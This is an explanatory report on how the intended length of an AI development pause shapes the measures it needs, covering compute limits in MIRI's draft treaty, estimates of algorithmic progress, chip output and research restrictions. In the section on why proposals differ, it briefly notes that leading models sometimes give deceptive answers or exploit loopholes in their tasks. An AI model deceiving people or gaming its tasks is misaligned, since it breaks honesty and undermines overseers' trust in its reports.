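# How the intended length of an AI pause changes the measures it needs

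## What an AI pause restricts and how long proposals would have it last

An AI pause is a halt to training AI systems more capable than an agreed level, for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Companies could adopt one voluntarily, one government could impose it domestically, or several governments could agree to it by treaty. In a slowdown, development continues but is deliberately kept slower. Most proposals for a pause or a slowdown would leave existing systems in use.

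Proposed pauses range from six months to several decades. The length affects which measures a pause needs because algorithms improve, chips accumulate, hidden hardware keeps working and enforcement weakens, all at different rates. Rules strict enough for a six-month pause may do very little in the eighth year of a longer one.

### What goes into a more capable system

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. To train one, a developer feeds it huge amounts of text and other data, and a training procedure gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the output. How capable the system becomes depends on the chips, how long they run, the algorithms (the design of the network and of the training procedure) and the data. Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, so a thousand chips running for a hundred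 days provide roughly as much as ten thousand running for ten. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, and this reduction is called algorithmic progress.

Most pause proposals target compute because it is the physical ingredient in AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in human extinction. The treaty's verification is based on chips, which are expensive, specialised and made through a concentrated supply chain. Training a leading model takes thousands of them working together. Governments can follow shipments, look for unusual power consumption and send inspectors. A better training method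 is harder to track because it can be sent in an email. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, likewise calls compute a significant source of leverage in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), and says algorithmic research is much harder to monitor or prevent.

Another advantage of compute for a regulator is that a developer can calculate how much a training run will use before it starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what the finished system can do until people test it. However, compute is only a proxy for capability, and the capability that a given amount of compute produces keeps changing.

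For that reason, Scher and colleagues add a research restriction, a ban or licence requirement on work that would make training more efficient or the agreement harder to verify. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Eli Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, uses a model to estimate that if a company delayed a large training run by six weeks while its research continued, the median delay to dangerous capabilities would be two or three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay, but even one several times longer would be much shorter than six weeks.

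### The units and a running example

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the number of FLOP in a training run measures the run's size. (FLOP/s measures speed.) A compute limit is a number of FLOP above which the rules forbid a run or require monitoring.

Because chips come in many kinds, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of a single H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. At the low numerical precision that suits AI training, an H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of that because chips spend time waiting and transferring data. If an H100 runs at half its maximum rate, it performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second.

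The running example is MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, which would forbid any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university group or a small company could still work within the limit.

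The limit on the size of unmonitored clusters supports the ceiling on training compute by making a forbidden run take years instead of days. At the rate above, sixteen H100s deliver 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP a second, so they pass the monitoring threshold in about a week and need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s reaches it in twelve days, and one of 100,000 in under three hours.

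By the same arithmetic, the length of a pause matters even if algorithms do not improve. Sixteen chips running without a break complete about 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in six months, which is a quarter of the limit. In five years they complete ten times as much and exceed the limit.

A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would stop new training at a scale several times smaller than developers had already reached, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training used about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both 2025 models that anyone can download. They set the limit low on purpose because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they expect that governments may change it during negotiations or afterwards.

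### Six months, five years, decades

The best-known proposal for a short pause is an open letter of March 2023, in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). If the laboratories refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The proposed pause applied to systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and the letter set no threshold in FLOP.

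*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, includes a five-year pause within a longer plan. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2040* calls this course of action Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. For roughly the first half of the decade, the governments limit AI to the level of top human experts. From 2035 they pause outright and use the time for safety work.

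MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues write of a halt lasting "potentially decades".

| Length | Proposal | What stops | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least six months | Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The passing of time, with an extension possible |
| Five years, within a ten-year delay | Plan A, AI Futures Project | Development beyond top human experts | The year 2040 in the scenario |
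| Potentially decades | MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues | Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Safety measures good enough to proceed |

One current legislative proposal does not fit in the first column because its sponsors give no length for the pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. The ban covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The pause covers advanced AI development generally and lasts until a new federal regulator is running and has rules and a review process for models. Individuals who break either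 prohibition could face up to 20 years in prison.

After the pause, companies would submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department towards international agreements, but the domestic pause would not wait for them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to pausing before such agreements are in place. Joey Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, 2026) that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

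The bill defines the systems it would ban by their abilities. It would outlaw any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, which include the ability to deceive humans and the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors themselves described current models as able to automate research to build smarter AI. By their account, the bill would ban systems that leading laboratories already run.

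Schlangen's reading fits the quoted wording. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a particular speed-up counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and inspectors can't settle the question by counting chips. A FLOP limit is cruder and will catch some harmless runs while missing some dangerous ones, but both sides of an agreement can check compliance with it.

### What brings a pause to an end

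A fixed end date is the simplest arrangement. Companies can plan around it, keep their research teams together and treat the loss as a delay. They can also use the pause to prepare for its end. Writers on the subject use the term "overhang" for chips and ideas that accumulate unused during a pause and then allow a sudden jump in capability. A pause with a fixed end date also ends on that date whether or not anyone has made AI safer.

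With a renewable term, the parties stop for a set period and then decide whether to extend the pause. The nuclear powers tried something like this in 1958, when President Eisenhower offered to suspend American weapons tests for a year at a time. The informal moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Renewal gives governments a regular chance to tighten a limit that has become too loose, but also to leave. A pause can also last much longer than its first term. Germany's government announced a three-month nuclear power moratorium after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and by that summer parliament had voted to close all of Germany's reactors.

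Other proposals would end the pause when a condition is met, and some conditions are much harder to meet than others. Sanders and Casar ask for a working regulator with rules in place, which a determined government might manage in a year or two. A separate bill, from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A divided Congress could leave that condition unmet for years.

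The hardest conditions to meet concern safety. Scher and colleagues cite a late 2025 statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. No one can set a date for that consensus in advance, but a conditional pause can be brief when its condition is modest. In July 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain recombinant DNA experiments until scientists had assessed the hazards, and participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules the following February.

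Someone also has to judge whether a safety condition holds. Carlsmith separates "red-lighting", which means halting progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. An international body could find green-lighting far harder, because its evaluators might need to see algorithms and other secrets that the participating countries do not want to share. Governments could put this problem off and concentrate on the halt. But Carlsmith warns that if some progress continues despite the halt, they may have to decide what to approve quite soon, with no institution ready to do it.

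### Why the proposals differ in length

Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how long it will take to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Dario Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is the most optimistic of the writers here. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he says a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to display the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Current models do display it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

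That argument supports a slowdown, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that developers can build it safely. The last reason is in effect a condition, because Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that developers could not build it safely.

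Lifland disputes the time estimate and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even allowing for the companies' plans to have AI speed up safety research. America's lead over China is far shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would require an international deal. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing.

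The AI Futures Project would use the time for more than alignment. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, also list spreading the benefits of AI and keeping unprecedented power out of a few hands. Both are political tasks that faster safety research would not finish. The group does not expect to prevent superintelligence for good, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but wants the world to be ready when it comes.

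Scher and colleagues decline to estimate how long a pause should last. They argue that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, including regulators and any future standards body, so a halt should last until the problem is solved. As evidence, they note that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still get leading models to produce output that the developers tried to block, and the models sometimes give deceptive answers or exploit loopholes in their tasks. This is a better reason to doubt a two-year schedule than to choose any particular longer one. It is still a sound reason to prepare for decades, because governments can end a durable agreement early but may be unable to strengthen a weak one once it has begun to fail.

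Length also determines who has to take part. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States could stop alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A longer pause has to cover the whole world. Some industry leaders have made their support conditional on broad participation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would back a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

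A broad pause also carries risks. Carlsmith, who favours building the capacity to slow down, worries most that international restraint would concentrate power and centralise AI development, or unwisely give up ground to authoritarian regimes.

### When a pause holds

Whatever its length, a pause faces the same test. Some compute will always escape it. Part of this is legal, such as clusters under the 16-chip ceiling, and part is unmonitored compute, meaning chips whose location or use the enforcing governments do not know. A secret programme, AI development hidden from the other parties in breach of the pause, would run on whatever it could gather. The pause holds while

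*compute a violator can use < compute a forbidden system needs.*

Smuggling more chips or running them for longer raises the left side of the inequality, and algorithmic progress lowers the right side, so escaped compute becomes "increasingly potent", as Carlsmith puts it.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a system beyond the agreed level takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP when the pause begins. Sixteen H100s would need about 2,000 years to train it, and a hidden stock of 1,000 would need about 32. If better algorithms cut the requirement to a tenth, the hidden stock would need a little over three years, or about four months if it also grew to 10,000 chips. The 32-year programme could defeat only a pause lasting several decades. The three-year programme could also defeat a five-year pause, but only the four-month programme could defeat a six-month one.

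Time also matters because governments can stop a breach they discover. Catch-up time is the number of months a secret programme needs to reach the capability at which the leader has stopped. Inspectors must find the programme and governments must act against it within that time, through sanctions, seizure of the chips or something more forceful. The response window is the catch-up time that remains after discovery. If a programme needs twelve months to catch up and inspectors find it after nine, governments have three months to agree on what they have seen, decide what to do and do it.

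## Algorithmic progress and the loss of force of a fixed compute limit

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute that a forbidden system needs, so a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable systems each year. Whether a limit agreed today will still block forbidden systems in five years depends on the speed of this progress, and estimates of that speed differ by more than a factor of ten.

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method measures how many times more compute the old method needs to reach the same score. If the new method needs 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and the old one needed 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, the gain is three.

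### The source of the threefold figure

Most writers on compute limits assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023. Their analysis used about 231 of these, for which they knew the date, size, amount of training text and score on one of three standard tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

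To extract a trend, they started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and its data:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

Here *L* is the prediction error, *N* the model's number of adjustable parameters and *D* the amount of training text. *E* is the error that remains however large the model becomes, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that each year of progress has the same effect as multiplying *N* and *D* by fixed factors, so a newer model of a given size performs like a larger, older one. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so multiplying the two factors together gives the equivalent yearly gain in compute.

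In the paper's preferred version of the formula, the compute needed for a given score halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people round to three, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

The real uncertainty is larger. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, and pooling the ten best widened the interval for the halving time to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain anywhere in their data. Developers were also enlarging their models while they improved their methods, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The data cover only pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. They leave out post-training, the later stages in which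 developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

Anson Ho, one of the study's lead authors, has since become more doubtful. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Ho says that this kind of model assumes every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate as much as nine times slower. Ho calls that "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". A recalculation with updated data kept the central estimate at threefold but widened the interval to 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

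### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Estimates based on newer models are higher. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's draft treaty, examined models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of a combined benchmark score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute required fell 16-fold a year. In an average weighted by Scher's judgement, it fell about 60-fold a year, halving every two months. For the following year, Scher expected a fall of roughly 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

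Estimates of algorithmic progress can be badly wrong when they come from trends fitted to only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken as a trend, that is a fivefold gain in training efficiency in one month, or more than 200-million-fold a year. Ho, who gives this example, has a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training together, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, but says the guess might change from day to day.

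*The Price of Progress* (2025) studies the cost of running models instead of training them. It looks at models that anyone can download, removes the effect of cheaper hardware and finds that better algorithms cut the cost of reaching a given benchmark score about threefold each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the match between this rate and the training figure as a reason to pool the two. The match is mildly reassuring but doesn't settle much, because the cost of running a model can fall for reasons unrelated to the cost of training one.

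Scher's estimate is for "catch-up" progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. A secret programme would benefit from this kind of progress first, since it would begin by catching up to where the leaders stopped. Going further takes different work, and the catch-up rate is weak evidence of how fast that work would go.

### Small training runs gained less

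All these figures treat progress as one multiplier that applies equally to every training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption and found it false. The researchers took a small transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, removed recent improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, and including the switch to transformers itself, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, far less than the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains would suggest. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the researchers found a total gain of less than 100-fold for small runs, compared with 22,000-fold in the earlier study.

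They found most of the missing gain by varying the size of the runs. Before 2017 most language models used an older design called the LSTM. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy error target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, and the gap kept growing with scale. If that trend is extended to the 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP of a typical notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. The total gain since 2012 is then about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP the total might be only 20-fold, which is less than chips improved over a similar period.

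The large-scale figure rests on a very long extrapolation. As Ho points out, the LSTM runs all used less than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. But a separate experiment supports the finding for small runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author combined each year's public training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections, and trained models using up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. Over the period, better data cut the compute needed 12-fold and better methods cut it 3.7-fold. The newest data and the newest method together cut it only 1.57-fold a year, about half the usual rate.

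So small runs have gained less than large ones. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as small. An H100 can perform 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in under three hours, while MIRI's draft would require monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and forbid runs above 10<sup>24</sup>. Gundlach and colleagues find large gains at the scale just below that limit, so their result gives little reason to expect slow progress there. It does make it less likely that someone will soon train a dangerous system on a home computer.

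### What a fixed limit loses

The table gives the factor by which the FLOP needed for a given capability would fall. "Half" and "a quarter" refer to the exponential rate, so at a quarter of the rate, four years bring as much progress as one year at the full rate.

| Rate of progress | Six months | Five years | Ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threefold a year | 1.7 | 243 | about 59,000 |
| Half that rate | 1.3 | 16 | 243 |
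| A quarter of that rate | 1.1 | 3.9 | 16 |
| Tenfold a year | 3.2 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

In the earlier illustration, a system beyond the agreed level takes 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train when the pause begins, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold each year, a run just under the ceiling could train that system after a little over six years. If progress were a quarter as fast, this would take 25 years, and if the cut were tenfold each year, it would take three.

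The figure of ten billion isn't credible, because it would mean that a single H100 could train the system in under two minutes. No one has evidence that such a rate could last a decade. The table includes the figure only to show how quickly a guess that is reasonable for next year becomes absurd when extended.

For a six-month pause, the assumed rate of algorithmic progress hardly matters. Even at tenfold a year, the limit weakens by a factor of about three, which is small compared with the uncertainty about where to set it. Negotiators could compensate by setting the limit a few times lower at the start. Over five years, the limit weakens by a factor of between 4 and 100,000, depending on the rate, which is too wide a range for any safety margin to cover.

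### Whether progress would continue during a pause

These rates all come from a period when the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year. A pause would stop that growth, and would probably stop some of the algorithmic progress too.

Gundlach and colleagues show how this could happen. Suppose developers train a series of modern transformers, each with more compute than the last, and never change the method. The series seems to become 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it makes no progress compared with an ordinary transformer. In a pause, the relevant baseline is the best method available when the pause starts. Progress that comes from applying an old idea at a larger scale would end as soon as runs stopped growing.

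Finding new ideas may also take large experiments. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team from the University of Chicago reports that the biggest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but disappoint in large ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which better algorithms add nothing until there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, research would not raise capabilities during a pause, but developers could use the resulting ideas once large training runs resumed.

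The best evidence on the other side comes from a paper by Peter Barnett of MIRI. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The same is true of a cap of eight H100s, and MIRI's draft would let people use sixteen without monitoring. The experiments in the original transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight older chips and took about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP in total, which one H100 could perform in eleven hours.

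A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP to develop because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors could check them without training whole models. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Barnett counts the compute behind the first paper on an idea, and acknowledges in the catalogue that this leaves out failed attempts and most later tests at scale. The transformer took little compute to invent, but its full value became clear only when people trained far larger models with it. Under a pause, researchers could keep inventing methods but would find it much harder to tell which of them work at large scale. They would also adapt by running smaller experiments and working on methods suited to small models, which are the methods a violator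 with few chips would want.

The compute used to develop a typical algorithmic innovation has also been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year in Barnett's data, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at that level might slow progress. MIRI's ceiling is also 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but it applies to each run separately, while Barnett adds up all the experiments in a paper. MIRI's ceiling would therefore restrict research less than the matching figures suggest.

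In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, under one set of assumptions, an AI able to take over the programming work in AI research arrives in 2030 by default. If the compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, so the remaining progress takes about four times as long. A freeze causes a much shorter delay when AI is already close to automating the work. If growth stops only at the start of 2029, the delay is about a year.

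Part of the fourfold slowdown comes from training runs no longer getting bigger, so algorithmic progress itself slows by less than a factor of four. In a simplified calculation based on the same model, growth in experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort. When experiment compute stops growing, algorithmic progress slows gradually towards 30% of the rate it would otherwise have had, and it averages about half that rate over the first twelve years. On these assumptions, the row for half the rate is the better guide, with a 16-fold loss in five years and a 243-fold loss in ten.

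But the model run only stops compute growth. Laboratories keep all the compute they already have and can go on training at the largest scale they have reached. A pause that also held every run below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would slow algorithmic progress much more, perhaps to a quarter of its old rate. No one has measured progress under a strict limit, since no such limit has existed.

### AI agents, distillation and sudden jumps

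A halt to training leaves existing models running, and they can already do some of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for the software that serves models to users.

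Agents supply labour, which is only part of what research needs. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, discusses a review of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. By the company's internal index, overall progress in capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026, while staff informally reported that AI tools had made them twelve times as productive. If both figures are roughly right, most of the extra productivity did not turn into faster progress. O'Shei attributes this to the need to test each idea on a cluster. Phil Trammell argues in a July 2026 report, listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, that even millions of automated researchers would also be constrained by having to divide up their work and combine the results.

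Agents would be most useful in research that needs only small experiments, which may include work on data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Patel's experiment that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find through trial and error, by training small models on different selections of text. Ho also suspects that progress from better data depends less on scale than progress from new designs. If so, a compute limit would do little to stop the type of progress that contributed most in Patel's small runs. A training halt could even help the agents, because chips that had been training models could run agents instead, unless the rules prevented it.

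Distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, also reduces the need for compute. In an early example that Ho describes, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. A violator who can query a leading model can thus catch up with little compute. By itself, distillation doesn't produce a model more capable than the teacher, so it shortens a secret programme's catch-up time without bringing a system beyond the agreed level much closer. The capability of the best model that people can still use during a pause therefore matters as much as the FLOP limit.

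Some methods may also spread slowly. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that part of the efficiency gain is proprietary, so a programme without access to a leading laboratory's methods would start some way behind. It also finds that more compute explains most of the advance at the frontier, and that better techniques matter most below it, where any violator of a pause would be working.

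Progress is also less even than the exponential rates suggest. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress, and Gundlach and colleagues put the gain far higher at large scale. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, brought another roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks.

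A jump of this size would weaken a limit much faster than the average rate suggests. If someone published a sevenfold improvement in the second month of a six-month pause, the limit would immediately become seven times weaker, whereas the average trend predicts a factor of 1.7 over the whole six months. Such jumps have been rare, with perhaps two or three in the past decade, so one probably would not happen during a six-month pause. One may well happen during a five-year pause, and one should be expected during a ten-year pause. Researchers might not recognise it at first, because a pause would allow only small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues note that a method that helps mainly at large scale can look ordinary in those.

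### Lowering the limit over time

Governments could respond by lowering the limit as methods improve. The 2023 proposal for a *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, an international body with the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI, called for flexible limits for this reason. The main advantage of adjusting the limit is that inspectors can keep checking chip use. Governments can also easily raise a limit that turns out too strict. A lower limit allows only smaller experiments, which should slow the progress that made the reduction necessary.

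The longer a pause lasts, the more work the compute limit has to prohibit. To keep pace with threefold annual progress, MIRI's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> after five years, an amount a single H100 can perform in seven weeks. After ten years it would be 1.7 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which takes the same chip less than five hours and is less than the experiments in the original transformer paper used. The ceiling would fall below the draft's current monitoring threshold after just over four years. From then on, work that a university group can do today without telling anyone would be illegal, and inspectors would have to look for it in far more places. At a quarter of that rate of progress, the ceiling would take almost 17 years to reach the monitoring threshold.

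Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that limits on compute would probably be unworkable if algorithmic progress let a single consumer graphics card train a catastrophically dangerous model. Small training runs have gained less from algorithmic progress than large ones, which suggests that this point is further off than a simple extrapolation implies but doesn't rule it out.

Governments would also have to choose how fast to lower the limit. If they lower it threefold a year while algorithms improve tenfold a year, it will be about 400 times too high after five years. If they lower it tenfold a year while algorithms improve only threefold, they will ban a great deal of harmless work. They could measure progress each year, for instance by having an approved laboratory retrain a reference model with the latest published methods, but this would miss any methods discovered by a secret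 programme.

A training limit, however low, also does not restrict inference scaling, which means getting better results from an existing model by running it for longer. Barnett suggests that if inference scaling made models dangerously capable, governments might have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

### Restricting research

The other response is to slow algorithmic progress. Barnett writes that governments would probably need *some* restrictions on AI research to restrain AI for "more than a few months". Ideally, the restrictions would cover only work that raises general capabilities, so that people could keep improving AI that does not pose the same danger.

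Even a weak restriction on algorithmic progress becomes more valuable the longer a pause lasts, because it slows the rate at which that progress compounds. If a rule halves the exponential rate, the factor by which a fixed compute limit loses force over ten years drops from 59,000 to its square root, 243. Lowering the limit 243-fold to keep its force is still a large change, but within the range that inspectors could follow. Over six months, the same rule only reduces the factor from 1.7 to 1.3, which is hardly worth the trouble.

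In a long pause, restrictions on research should start early, because governments can tighten a loose compute limit later but can't make researchers forget a published method. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse. A restriction that starts in the fourth year misses everything published in the first three. But early in the pause, the compute limit still seems to be working and the case for a research ban looks weakest.

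Restricting algorithmic research would have a large downside, because the same research that erodes a compute limit also makes AI cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributes about a factor of three to algorithms. People who use AI for medicine, teaching or business would lose much of this benefit. In the 2025 catalogue, Barnett accepts that a restriction would delay AI's benefits along with its risks, and considers the trade-off worthwhile.

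The line between permitted and forbidden work would also be hard to draw. FlashAttention, one of the innovations in the catalogue, performs a standard step of a transformer's calculation faster and with less memory traffic, without changing the result. It is ordinary, useful computer science that also makes large training runs cheaper. Banning such work would restrict university departments that have nothing to do with advanced AI, but exempting it would leave a good part of the problem unaddressed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that monitoring or steering algorithmic research is uncommon today, largely because of political and practical difficulties, including concerns about harming innovation and about whether regulators are capable of it.

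Enforcement is uncertain too, even with regular interviews of researchers. Barnett points out that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state unwilling to open its military data centres to inspection is unlikely to open a classified research programme. Other governments would then wonder what it was discovering, even if no such programme existed. But few people can currently advance the frontier, and a government that recruited many of them for secret work might struggle to hide their absence.

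AI agents weaken that last point, because a rule for monitoring a few thousand human experts does little if a model can do their work. Barnett expects restrictions aimed at people to be far less effective once AI can automate the research. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. An effective research restriction would then have to cover what people ask existing models to do, and inspectors would have to monitor models running on clusters far too small to train them.

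## Chip production during a pause and the restart afterwards

A ban on large training runs does not stop the chip factories, and the world's stock of compute grows while they keep working. Some of the new chips may reach a secret programme, and nearly all of them will be available to developers when the pause ends. Factories also produce more computing power each year, and a given amount of it becomes cheaper and needs less electricity.

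### Output, price and power

In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which the sales data do not yet include.

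For a pause, this trend means more total capacity. The estimate covers new sales, but the total stock grows at about the same rate once sales have risen steadily for a few years, because recent chips make up most of it. At 2.5-fold growth, the last two years of sales account for 84% of the computing power ever sold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026 reports a similar headline figure, with total capacity up 2.6-fold in a year.

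A given sum of money also buys more computing power over time. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by their cost. After inflation, performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%), a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. Most of the gain came as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market from mid-2024, so three years of data are weak evidence for a long-run rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a longer doubling time of roughly 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

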